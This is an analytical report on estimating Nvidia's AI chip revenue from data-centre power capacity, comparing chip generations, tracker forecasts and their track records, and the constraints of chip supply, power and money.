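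Customers' costs seem to be rising too, though less quickly. Bernstein's total for Vera Rubin is 17% higher than its total for Blackwell. Much of the increase comes from memory and storage, which Bernstein expects to cost $3.2 million per rack, compared with about $2 million at earlier prices. Across the 3,557 racks that Bernstein fits into a gigawatt, the difference is about $4.3 billion. If memory became cheaper again, the cost per gigawatt could fall back towards Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia expects memory to become more expensive in 2027 and has already decided to raise its own prices.

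Epoch AI's flat cost per watt described earlier chips fairly well, but it is probably too low for data centres opening in 2027 and 2028. A forecast of $26 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin would leave out about a third of the spending on computing equipment.

The chip generation therefore affects the revenue forecast more than almost any error in estimating data-centre capacity. If 10 GW of IT power opens as forecast and Nvidia equips all of it, Nvidia's revenue would be $180 billion with Hopper, $250 billion with Blackwell or $400 billion with Vera Rubin. A forecaster would have to get the capacity wrong by 60% to cause an error as large as the difference between Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

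In practice, both generations ship at once for a year or more. Nvidia expected Vera Rubin to make up about 20% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that share, it would earn about $27 billion per gigawatt on average. The average would rise to $31 billion with Vera Rubin at half of revenue and $36 billion at 80%. Depending on how quickly customers move to the new systems, 10 GW would therefore bring in between about $270 billion and $360 billion.

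### Chips from other companies

Dean estimated that Nvidia supplied about 60% of the AI computing capacity sold in 2023 and 2024, with most of the rest coming from Google's TPUs.

Google designs TPUs but pays the chip company Broadcom to supply them, so adding Google's share to Broadcom's would count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, which is less than a comparable Nvidia chip would cost. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google spent about $22,000 on AI servers per H100e, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta spent $36,000 to $39,000. By the end of 2025, the TPU and Nvidia fleets were about equally power-efficient, so a gigawatt of TPUs probably brings chip companies much less revenue than a gigawatt of Nvidia chips.

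You can't always tell whose chips will go into a data centre from who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e from Nvidia and 458,000 from AMD at the end of 2025. Amazon makes Trainium chips, but in August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. If they are all Rubin chips, they will need roughly 5 to 7 GW of IT power. OpenAI has committed to about 12 GW of Nvidia systems, but has also signed deals for AMD and Trainium chips and is developing its own chip with Broadcom.

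Some new data centres won't contain AI chips. Huang put the revenue from ordinary computing at $3 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt, according to SiliconANGLE. This is about a tenth of the Vera Rubin figure, so forecasters using a tracker that counts all kinds of data centre need to exclude the ordinary ones first.

The example below starts with 10 GW of facility power from such a tracker. The PUE and the two shares are invented, and the revenue figure is the $27 billion average above.

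| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power due to open | | 10.0 GW |
| Convert to IT power | Peak PUE of 1.3 | 7.7 GW |
| Remove ordinary computing | 10% of IT power | 6.9 GW |
| Keep sites with Nvidia's chips | 70% of AI capacity | 4.8 GW |
| Nvidia's revenue | $27 billion per GW | $131 billion |

Multiplying 10 GW by $27 billion directly would give $270 billion, more than twice as much. The 70% in the table is Nvidia's share of gigawatts. Epoch AI's $26 billion covers all suppliers, so a forecast using that figure would need Nvidia's share of revenue instead.

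### Checking against Nvidia's sales

The conversion also works in reverse. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 represents 4.3 GW at $25 billion per gigawatt, or 2.7 GW at $40 billion. With Vera Rubin at 20% of revenue, the estimate is:

(0.8 × 107.6 ÷ 25) + (0.2 × 107.6 ÷ 40) ≈ 4.0 GW

A full year at that pace would equip about 16 GW of IT power. No tracker publishes how much AI capacity opens worldwide each quarter, so the comparison has to use annual forecasts. SynMax expected 14 to 16 GW of data centres of all kinds to open in the United States in 2026, or about 2.5 to 3.3 GW of IT power a quarter. The 21 GW that SynMax attributed to SemiAnalysis would be about 5.3 GW a quarter. Nvidia's 4.0 GW falls between the two forecasts but looks high, because both include buildings that use other companies' chips.

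The same was true a year earlier. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion in the same quarter of 2025, equivalent to 2.0 GW at $25 billion per gigawatt. Jefferies counted 8.9 GW of data centres opening worldwide that year, an average of 2.2 GW a quarter. If both capacity figures were right, Nvidia would have equipped nearly every new data centre in the world, which it clearly did not.

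Part of the explanation is timing. Chips that Nvidia sold by October 2026 will mostly start running around January 2027, when more capacity is likely to open than in an average quarter of 2026. Trackers also miss some sites, and some customers put new chips into existing buildings. The estimate of $25 billion per gigawatt could also be too low. If Nvidia earns $32 billion from a gigawatt of Blackwell, the October quarter represents 3.2 GW instead of 4.0. The public figures don't show how much each factor contributes, so this check can catch a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two but not one that is wrong by 20%.

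One part of Nvidia's business allows a closer comparison of revenue with capacity. Nvidia expects neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to grow from about 3 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 GW at the end of 2026, an average of 1.25 GW a quarter. The division that sells to neoclouds and other businesses took in $40 billion in the quarter to July, which represents 1.6 GW at $25 billion per gigawatt. The two figures match if neoclouds account for about three-quarters of the division's sales. But Nvidia supplied both the revenue and the capacity figures, so outsiders can't rule out an error that affects both.

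### The power needed by every AI chip sold

Epoch AI made the same kind of estimate for the whole industry. It added up the rated power of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Running all the chips at once would take about 30 GW of facility power, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

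The overhead of 2.5 comes from data centres with GB200 racks. It is the 1.74 used earlier multiplied by a peak PUE of about 1.44. At that PUE, the 30 GW of facility power supplies about 21 GW of IT power.

The overhead varies a lot between chips. It is 1.9 by the numbers above for a B300 in a hyperscaler's building, and about 2.9 for an H100, a 700 W chip in a less efficient server, in a building with a PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI says elsewhere that data centres typically draw about twice their chips' rated power. Using that ratio would lower the total from 30 GW to 24 GW.

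Both totals estimate the power the chips need rather than the power in use, because they include chips that customers had received but not installed, and some older chips that owners may have retired. Most of the 90% intervals on Epoch AI's sales estimates extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in its numbers for Amazon. An estimate of world capacity from chip sales may therefore be no more precise than one based on satellite images and permits.

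Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. They would draw about 1.2 GW of IT power, or about 6% of the 21 GW that all AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Their share of computing capacity was probably a little lower, because Trainium2 does less computing per watt than newer Nvidia chips.

The 30 GW figure cannot be used to check the coverage of Epoch AI's tracker, because Epoch AI calculated that coverage from the same chip sales.

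### Estimating total computing power

To estimate how much computing an AI company has, researchers often start with its power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips by assuming that the capacity OpenAI added each year held the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for the delay in deploying them.

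The chip mix has to be weighted by power because newer chips use more power. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, Nvidia sells a million chips that need 1,500 W each and a million that need 1,000 W each. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, 60 MW would go to the first type and 40 MW to the second.

The method gives 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The 1.3 GW that OpenAI added during 2025 accounts for about 1.36 million of these, or 1.04 million per gigawatt. This is between the table's figures for the H100 and the B200, as expected in a year when Nvidia's customers were moving from one to the other.

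The number of chips implied by OpenAI's 1.9 GW depends heavily on whether that figure was IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a probability of 90%, partly because 1.9 GW of facility power would imply surprisingly little computing, just over 1 million H100e. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bills and the rental price of GPUs, gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, which supports the IT power reading. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000.

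Gigawatts can be a poor guide to spending when companies use different chips. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid less because it used many Trainium chips and TPUs, or because it added much of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI was also estimating a competitor's capacity and could have been wrong.

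Dean's *Compute Forecast*, written in April 2025 as part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, works in the opposite direction, estimating chip production first and then the power the chips would need. Dean expected production to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, limited by advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory) and by the supply of that memory. He also expected chips to become 1.35 times more efficient each year. Together these would multiply the world's stock of AI computing by about 2.25 a year.

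| End of year | AI computing in the world (Dean) | Facility power per H100e (Dean) | Total power (Dean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million H100e | 750 W | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million H100e | 700 W | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million H100e | 550 W | 62 GW |

Dean's forecast of computing capacity has held up well so far. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, or 72% of the 18 million that Dean expected from all companies. For 2026, he expected another 25 million. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from February to October was about $272 billion, or roughly 13 million H100e by the conversions above. Another quarter at October's pace would bring the year to 18 or 19 million. If Nvidia's share is still around 72%, the industry's total will be about 26 million.

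Dean's power forecast was much too low. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is 30 GW, twice his 15 GW and slightly more than he forecast for the end of 2026. The error came from his assumption of 750 W per H100e. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 needed about 1,120 W of IT power per H100e, or 1,340 to 1,570 W of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. At that facility power, his 18 million H100e would have needed 24 to 28 GW.

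His 550 W for 2027 is more plausible for new chips, since Rubin needs about 340 to 560 W of facility power per H100e. But 550 W is his average for all chips in use that year, including H100s and B200s.

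## How accurate have forecasts of capacity and of chip revenue been?

Anyone can check a revenue forecast against the chip maker's published results. Capacity forecasts are harder to check, because no official body counts new data-centre megawatts, and trackers overwrite their projections as they learn more. A fair test needs a vintage, which is a saved copy of a forecast or dataset as it stood on a given date. A few capacity vintages are public, enough to roughly compare the accuracy of capacity and revenue forecasts made one quarter, about a year, and three years or more ahead.

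The comparison also has to use growth in capacity, because chip sales depend mainly on growth rather than on total capacity. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives an example from 451 Research, the company's data-centre research group. In June 2025 the group expected US data centres to need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year. They needed about 64.4 GW, so the forecast was 10% too low. But the total had grown by 25% during 2025, so it must have started the year at about 51.5 GW. Assuming that the group hasn't since revised its starting figure, it had in effect forecast growth of 6.5 GW, about half the actual growth of 12.9 GW.

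### One quarter ahead

Nvidia forecasts its revenue every quarter. On 26 August 2026 it forecast $108 billion for the quarter ending 25 October (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Its actual revenue was $115.8 billion, 7% more. For the previous quarter, analysts had expected $92.2 billion and Nvidia reported $96.2 billion, 4% more.

These errors are small, but the forecasts were easy to make. Nvidia gave its guidance a month into the October quarter, when it knew its orders and most of its supply. At about $27 billion per gigawatt, the $7.8 billion of revenue it hadn't expected would equip roughly 0.3 GW, or three of the eight buildings at Abilene.

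Forecasts of capacity at individual sites have been less accurate, even a few weeks ahead. In early June 2026 Epoch AI projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach its next level of capacity on 1 July and that Amazon's New Carlisle would do so on 21 June. It now dates the Colossus 2 expansion to 15 June, two weeks earlier than projected. In September it was still projecting New Carlisle's next expansion, to 1,037 MW, for 19 October. The site had reached that figure by 6 November, according to Epoch AI's ranking. If the June and September projections for New Carlisle were for the same expansion, the June date was about four months too early.

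A site can also open earlier than the trackers expect. Helios, a former Bitcoin mine in Texas, began delivering power to the cloud company CoreWeave in early July 2026. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 Operational* reports that SynMax's model had predicted a start in early October, and that IIR Energy, which sells data on industrial projects, still listed a start date of 30 November. The site already had buildings and a power connection, so satellites had little new construction to detect.

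Satellite images are better at showing that a site can't open on time. Core Scientific had promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025 across several sites, including Denton, Texas. In late October, images of Denton showed several buildings with no chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say they warned their clients of delays. The warning was right, at least for Denton, where Epoch AI estimates that there was 67 MW of IT power at the end of December and 131 MW in late February.

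Chip revenue has been easier to predict one quarter ahead than the opening of particular sites. A forecast of the total across many sites would have a smaller error than a forecast for any one site, but trackers don't publish quarterly totals that anyone could check. A forecaster who only needs to predict Nvidia's revenue for the next quarter should start from the company's guidance, which was too low last time.

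### A list from September 2025

SynMax ran the most detailed public test of capacity forecasting. It selected every project due to open by 30 June 2026 from IIR Energy's list of US data centres as of 8 September 2025. These 168 projects totalled 11 GW. SynMax then checked which had opened.

Only 5.5 GW of the 11 GW that IIR Energy listed in September arrived on time, but another 5.3 GW opened by the end of June at projects not on the list. SynMax puts the market-wide total at about 10 GW, which seems to be a loose rounding, since the two parts add up to 10.8 GW. The list's total was therefore between 2% and 10% too high, although half of the capacity on it was late.

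Developers promised more capacity than they delivered on time, but the database omitted many projects, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. A forecaster who halved the listed 11 GW to 5.5 GW to allow for delays would have been far less accurate than one who used the full figure. Derating corrects only for delays, so the forecaster also has to add capacity for sites that aren't on the list.

It is hard to tell how much of this balance was luck. Large data centres usually take more than ten months to build, so many of the missing projects must have been under construction when IIR Energy compiled its list. A database with better coverage would have included them. The balance might also not hold in a year when developers exaggerate more. Their claims for 2026 total more than 30 GW, about twice SynMax's estimate.

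SynMax mainly tested whether it could predict which projects would be late. It predicted a delay when a project's reported opening date was earlier than SynMax's own range of likely dates.

| Reported opening date | Projects | Capacity | Capacity that was late | Average shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% | 282 days |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 106 days |
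| Before its median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 69% | 192 days |

The top row is the most useful. Twelve developers claimed dates that would have required building faster than SynMax thought possible, and only one of them, with a 30 MW facility, met its date. The bottom row should be the sum of the other two but has 49 more projects. SynMax doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a 90-day window applied to each group.

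SynMax also gives different figures in its text and its table. In the text, it puts accuracy at the median date near 50%, as expected at the midpoint of a range, but the figures in the table are 66% of projects and 69% of capacity. Both could be right, because the group in the table also includes every project with a reported date before the median. A project whose reported date falls exactly on the median should have an even chance of being late, and projects with earlier dates should be late more often. SynMax doesn't make this distinction and describes the 69% as a coin flip.

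The results may be better for SynMax than the company realises. If 5.5 GW was late and SynMax had flagged 5.2 GW of it, only 0.3 GW of the 3.5 GW it had not flagged was late. That would mean 69% of the flagged capacity was late, compared with less than 10% of the unflagged capacity. This calculation assumes that SynMax defined "late" in the same way throughout, and it may not have. For example, a project due in December that opened in March would be late by its own due date but not by an end-of-June cutoff.

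SynMax sells these forecasts, and it chose the list, the period and the scoring rules. It tested how well it could find late projects on another company's list, not how accurate its own forecast of the total was. It says it eventually monitored most of the 5.3 GW that IIR Energy had missed, which suggests that it hadn't been watching all of that capacity in September 2025 either.

### The dispute over 2026

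In February 2026 Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50% of the data-centre capacity due to open worldwide that year would not open by December. About 140 projects totalling at least 16 GW were due, and only 5 GW was under construction. The prediction implies that 8 to 11 GW would open by the end of the year.

Sightline based this partly on the year before, when 26% of expected capacity was late and developers pushed back the dates of another 10% of projects. In *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026), a Sightline analyst said that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

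Bloomberg used Sightline's estimate in an article on 1 April about shortages of electrical equipment. Other outlets soon reported that half of the year's US data centres had been cancelled, which Sightline had not said. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same forecast to a firm called Currence. All the figures match Sightline's from February, including the 777 sites and 190 GW in the database, so this is not a separate estimate.

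Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline's sample was skewed. They think it consists mostly of large, publicly announced projects, many by inexperienced developers, and that such projects are the most likely to be late. A high rate of delay in that sample would be weak evidence of delays in the projects that hyperscalers build quietly for themselves. They pointed to their own forecasts for the end of 2026, which had changed by less than 5% in six months.

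Their examples show several ways for a project to be late:

- Data City, a 5 GW campus that Energy Abundance announced for Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. Satellite images show no work at the site, and the company's website has little on it except a contact button. A careful forecaster would never have counted this project for 2026.
- At Cloudburst's Texas campus, where only 50 MW was due in 2026, the developer broke ground in November 2025 but had not started on the shell by June.
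- DataOne promised the first 50 MW of its New Jersey site for Nebius in four months. Late deliveries and slow equipment installation stretched this to ten or eleven months, which is still quick for the industry. In June 2026 SynMax's drone images of the generators at Vineland, where the site is, suggested that only about 50 MW of the promised 100 MW was running.
- Oracle told investors in June that its New Mexico campus would start delivering to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis still expects first power in 2029, partly because the state has refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land.

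The New Mexico disagreement will be a good test because the two dates are so far apart. The other evidence for SemiAnalysis's accuracy is weaker. SemiAnalysis says it correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but the year isn't over, and the forecast has so far matched only CoreWeave's own guidance. A forecast that hardly changes may still be consistently wrong.

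A small revision to total capacity can also mean a larger revision to growth. SemiAnalysis seems to be forecasting total capacity at the end of the year. If a quarter of all colocation capacity at the end of 2026 had opened during that year, a 5% revision to the total would be a 20% revision to the year's new capacity, which is the figure that matters for chip sales.

SynMax's forecast of 14 to 16 GW for the United States lies between the two positions, and IIR Energy gives the same 21 GW that SynMax attributes to SemiAnalysis. In July, SynMax's explanation was that projects were struggling to reach construction, but in a later post it blamed the supply of advanced packaging for chips. Its capacity forecast may therefore no longer be independent evidence about chip sales.

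SynMax's data was also the basis for a report that about 40% of US sites due in 2026 were at risk of delay, with major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others set to be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes two of OpenAI's Texas sites. At the 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, due in the second half of 2026, images from early April showed six plots cleared for ten buildings, with signs of development on only one. SynMax thought one building might open by December. At the 1.2 GW site in Milam County, only one building was under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all said their projects were on schedule. The Milam site still had no power online in July, according to Epoch AI.

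### What has opened so far in 2026

There is no complete count for 2026 yet, but the SynMax test allows an estimate of the pace. If 10 to 10.8 GW opened in the United States between 8 September 2025 and the end of June 2026, the pace was slightly more than 1 GW a month, or about 6.5 GW in the first half of 2026. Reaching 14 to 16 GW for the year would take another 7.5 to 9.5 GW in the second half, which is plausible with construction speeding up. Reaching 21 GW would take 14.5 GW in the second half, more than double the earlier pace.

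Data for the largest sites shows rapid growth but can't settle the question. New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene and Meta's Prometheus have together added about 2.4 GW of IT power since January, using Epoch AI's estimates. That is about 3 GW of facility power, a fifth of what SynMax expects for the whole country. (This uses Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2, 1,246 MW. An earlier estimate of 946 MW would lower the increase to 2.1 GW.)

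SynMax's range therefore looks the most likely to be right, though the final months could still change this. Sightline was right that announced dates are unreliable, and the September 2025 list had an even worse record than the 26% that Sightline found for 2025. But Sightline's percentages describe only a list of projects, and projects that aren't on the list also open, so the percentages were not a good basis for saying that the total would fall by half.

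### Five sites due to pass one gigawatt

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five named sites would probably each pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026, and gave a month for each. At a typical PUE of 1.3, 1 GW of facility power is roughly 770 MW of IT power. The table compares those months with Epoch AI's later estimates.

| Site | Forecast month | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed by late March | About 2 months |
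| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed by mid-June | Up to 4 months |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026 (borderline) | At most 676 MW of IT power by late 2026 | 8 months or more |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW of IT power by late 2026 | 6 months or more |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene | July 2026 | Passed in November | About 4 months |

All five were late. Three were within Epoch AI's usual margin of six months, and Fayetteville was a borderline case from the start. The consistent lateness is more worrying than the length of any one delay, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out when the forecasts are added together.

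The combined forecast was closer. It implied that the five sites would have at least 5 GW of facility power by July. The sites reached that total around November, because New Carlisle and Colossus 2 kept growing well past 1 GW and made up for shortfalls at the Microsoft and Meta sites. A forecaster who used the total to predict chip purchases would have been about four months early, enough to put billions of dollars of revenue in the wrong quarter.

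### Revenue about a year ahead

Nvidia gave investors its first forecast for a full year ahead in August 2026, when it issued supply-limited guidance of about 70% growth for fiscal year 2028. Gerut calculates that this implies revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion. Analysts had expected about $570 billion, or 17 to 19% less.

Analysts' consensus for the year ending January 2028 was almost a fifth below Nvidia's own guidance. This isn't yet a forecasting error, because the year hasn't happened, but it shows how far the consensus could be from the company's own view about 17 months before the end of the period. The analysts' estimate for the current fiscal year was closer. Their forecast of 44% growth to $570 billion implies a base of about $396 billion for the year ending January 2027. Nvidia has already taken in more than $285 billion in nine months, so if revenue stays at its October level,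 the year will come to more than $400 billion. The analysts' estimate for the current year is therefore probably a little too low, and their estimate for the quarter just ended was about 4% too low.

Earlier consensus forecasts would allow a better test, but old estimates are mostly in paid databases such as S&P Global's Visible Alpha. Nvidia's revenue is hard to forecast because it has grown so fast. In the October quarter it was 103% higher than a year earlier. A forecast of 50% growth, which would be extraordinary for almost any other company of that size, would have underestimated revenue by 26%.

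Forecasts of chip numbers may have been more accurate than forecasts of revenue. In April 2025, Dean forecast 2026 chip production from the capacity of chip factories rather than data centres. His chip forecast looks close to the actual figure so far, although his power forecast was much too low.

Forecasts of capacity a year ahead have a mixed record, and the evidence doesn't show that capacity is easier to predict than chip revenue. IIR Energy's list was within about 10% of the total ten months ahead, but Epoch AI's five sites were months late, and 451 Research missed half of the growth six months ahead. In mid-2026, forecasts for that year from companies with satellite images still ranged from 14 to 21 GW. Analysts' revenue forecasts were wrong by a similar amount, going by the gap between their fiscal 2028 figure and Nvidia's.

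Capacity forecasts have one advantage at this range, because they can rule out some outcomes. In April 2026, an analyst with satellite images could see that 1.4 GW would not open in Shackelford County by December, and could not have learned this from Nvidia's accounts. This helps more in forecasting which companies will be short of computing power than in forecasting Nvidia's total sales, since other customers might take the chips.

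### Three years or more ahead

Long-range capacity forecasts have changed too much to be a reliable guide to chip demand. In seven months, BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast for the United States by 52%, from about 78 GW to 118 GW. Over the same period it raised its 2035 forecast more, by 83%, from about 106 GW to 194 GW.

451 Research made an almost identical change. Between June 2025 and April 2026, it raised its forecast of US data-centre grid demand in 2030 by 56%, from 117.1 GW to 183.2 GW, according to S&P Global. The implied growth between the end of 2025 and 2030 roughly doubled, from 59 GW to 119 GW, so a forecast of chip purchases over those five years based on these figures would also have doubled.

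Similar increases from two forecasters shouldn't count as strong confirmation, because forecasters see the same project announcements. BloombergNEF raised its figure mainly because developers had announced more projects, and it says most public forecasts of US capacity have gone up in the past year. If the announcements are too optimistic, these forecasts could all be too high.

Forecasters disagree about how much capacity the country has now, so a 2030 forecast can look badly wrong simply because its author started from a different number. SynMax's *Vulcan Monthly Update* reports 37 GW and says this could double by the end of 2027, although SynMax doubts many of the 2027 dates because work at those sites hasn't begun. Goldman Sachs expects about 95 GW by then, more than twice its figure for the end of 2025, which must therefore be less than 48 GW. 451 Research's estimate of demand, 64.4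 GW, is higher than either firm's estimate of current capacity, partly because it includes crypto mines.

BloombergNEF has a second forecast that starts from expected chip sales instead of construction. It implies that the United States would add 207 GW of data-centre capacity between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else held back building. BloombergNEF's construction forecast is 63 GW lower, a difference of almost a third, and the real gap is larger because the chip-based scenario covers only AI servers. Both forecasts can be right only if customers replace old chips faster or send more of them abroad.

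Public forecasting platforms have been of little help so far. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) had an estimate of 64.8 million H100-equivalents in October 2025, when only three people had forecast. That already looks too low. Dean's figure of 18 million for the end of 2025 plus the roughly 26 million that Nvidia's sales suggest for 2026 gives 44 million, so the estimate implies only 21 million more in 2027. Chip makers would have to sell less computing power in 2027 than in 2026, while Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 70%.

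Another question, Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025), is due to close on 18 December 2026. It asks how large the biggest US site planned for completion by 2030 will be, according to Epoch AI. When the question opened, the answer was Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 3,328 MW planned by 2027. Epoch AI's latest projection for Fairwater is 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028, or about 2,700 to 3,200 MW of facility power, depending on the PUE. The planned campus is therefore probably smaller as well as later. The lowest answer option is "less than 3,000 MW", and whether it proves correct may depend on how Epoch AI converts IT power to facility power.

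Nvidia has no comparable record of long-range revenue forecasts, since it made its first forecast for a full year ahead only a few months ago. But a 2030 revenue forecast based on capacity can't be more reliable than the capacity forecast, unless the errors happen to offset each other. It also needs a figure for revenue per gigawatt, which for Nvidia has more than doubled in two chip generations. Someone who had forecast 2030 chip revenue from 451 Research's June 2025 figures, then updated both capacity and revenue per gigawatt a year later, could easily have got three or four times the original answer.

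## When do chip sales stop following power capacity?

A forecast of data-centre capacity can be exactly right and still give the wrong number of chips, because a company needs more than a building to run them. It also needs the chips and the money to pay for them. The scarcest of these inputs is the binding constraint, and it alone sets how much companies can deploy in a given period:

Chips deployed = the smallest of (chips that factories can make, chips that powered space can hold, chips that buyers can pay for)

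Capacity predicts chip purchases only while powered space is the smallest of the three. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the binding constraint changes twice in three years. All figures are in gigawatts of IT power so that the columns are comparable.

| Year | Factories can make | Powered space can hold | Buyers can pay for | Chips deployed | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
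| 1 | 14 GW | 10 GW | 18 GW | 10 GW | Powered space |
| 2 | 16 GW | 20 GW | 22 GW | 16 GW | Chip supply |
| 3 | 28 GW | 24 GW | 30 GW | 24 GW | Powered space |

A forecaster who counts only buildings predicts chip deployment of 10, 20 and 24 GW in years 1, 2 and 3. The forecast is right in years 1 and 3 but 25% too high in year 2. It predicts that deployment will double that year, but the actual increase is 60%. Better satellite images wouldn't correct this error, because building capacity doesn't limit deployment in year 2. Another 2 GW of buildings would add 2 GW of chips in year 1 but none in year 2.

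The table unrealistically assumes that nothing carries over from one year to the next. Suppose buyers take all 14 GW of chips in year 1 and store the 4 GW that they can't plug in. In year 2 they buy another 16 GW, which gives them 20 GW of chips to install in 20 GW of space. Deployment doubles from 10 GW to 20 GW, as the building count predicts, but chip sales rise only from 14 GW to 16 GW. When buyers stockpile, construction can therefore be a poor guide to the chip maker's revenue even if it predicts deployment very well.

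Nobody publishes which constraint is binding, but each one should leave different traces.

| Binding constraint | Uninstalled chips | Finished buildings | Older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Few | Some wait for racks | Stay in service |
| Powered space | Pile up with buyers | Fill as soon as they have power | Owners replace them early to free up power |
| Money | Pile up with the chip maker | Some stay empty | Stay in service |

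Rental prices are less helpful for telling a chip shortage from a power shortage, because either one makes working chips scarce and pushes up rents.

### Buildings in late 2025, silicon in early 2026

Advanced packaging and data-centre power have both held back AI computing since ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026). The best-known evidence for a shortage of buildings comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. He said the supply of chips was fine, but "I don't have warm shells to plug into". A warm shell is an empty data centre ready for hardware (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*).

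Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that Microsoft slowed its construction earlier that year because it lacked power. The slowdown, which included the pause at Fairwater, may also have worsened the shortage by leaving Microsoft with fewer buildings to put chips in. Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting or where, so his remark is good evidence about Microsoft but weak evidence about the industry.

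According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, the company cited simultaneous shortages of power, financing, memory and chip factories, and customers were using all the Nvidia GPUs they had installed.

In January 2026 C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said that cloud companies were short of chips, not power. He had asked the cloud companies that buy from his customers, and they told him that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes his remarks and blames the shortage on TSMC's caution, since its investment was roughly flat after 2021 and fell in both 2023 and 2024.

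Cloud companies want TSMC to build more factories, so they have a reason to tell its chief executive, C. C. Wei, that chips are the bottleneck. But Wei relied on their answer in planning to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, up from $41 billion in 2025, and he admitted that the decision made him nervous. Most of a chip factory's costs come before it sells anything, so TSMC would lose heavily if the shortage turned out to be somewhere else.

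In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues made the same argument in more detail. All the main AI chip families were moving that year to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre manufacturing process, which until then had mostly been used for phone and PC chips. They expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC would need two years to add enough capacity to meet demand, because it first had to build the factory space.

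Memory was also in short supply. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. The packaging shortage, the main bottleneck earlier in the boom, was easing.

TSMC can raise the factory limit a little by giving AI companies capacity it had planned to use for phones. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At the wattages given earlier, those would fill roughly 1.8 to 2.4 GW, about half of what Nvidia sells in a quarter. The chips would also need more memory.

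Microsoft was probably short of buildings while other companies were short of chips. Nadella's and Wei's remarks were only a few months apart, and the whole industry is unlikely to have switched from one shortage to the other in that time. The evidence for a chip shortage in 2026 is stronger than for a building shortage, because it covers the whole market and TSMC invested because of it.

When chip supply, not power, is the limit, TSMC's investment is a better leading indicator of chip sales than data-centre construction. Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the spending planned for 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. Data on finished wafers gives much less warning, since Epoch AI assumes that chips are sold only about ten weeks after their wafers are finished.

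### Nvidia's guidance for fiscal 2028

In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 because supply was limited, although customers' plans pointed to a doubling. The difference is about $120 billion, enough to equip 3 to 4 GW of data centres at the revenue per gigawatt Nvidia is likely to earn by then.

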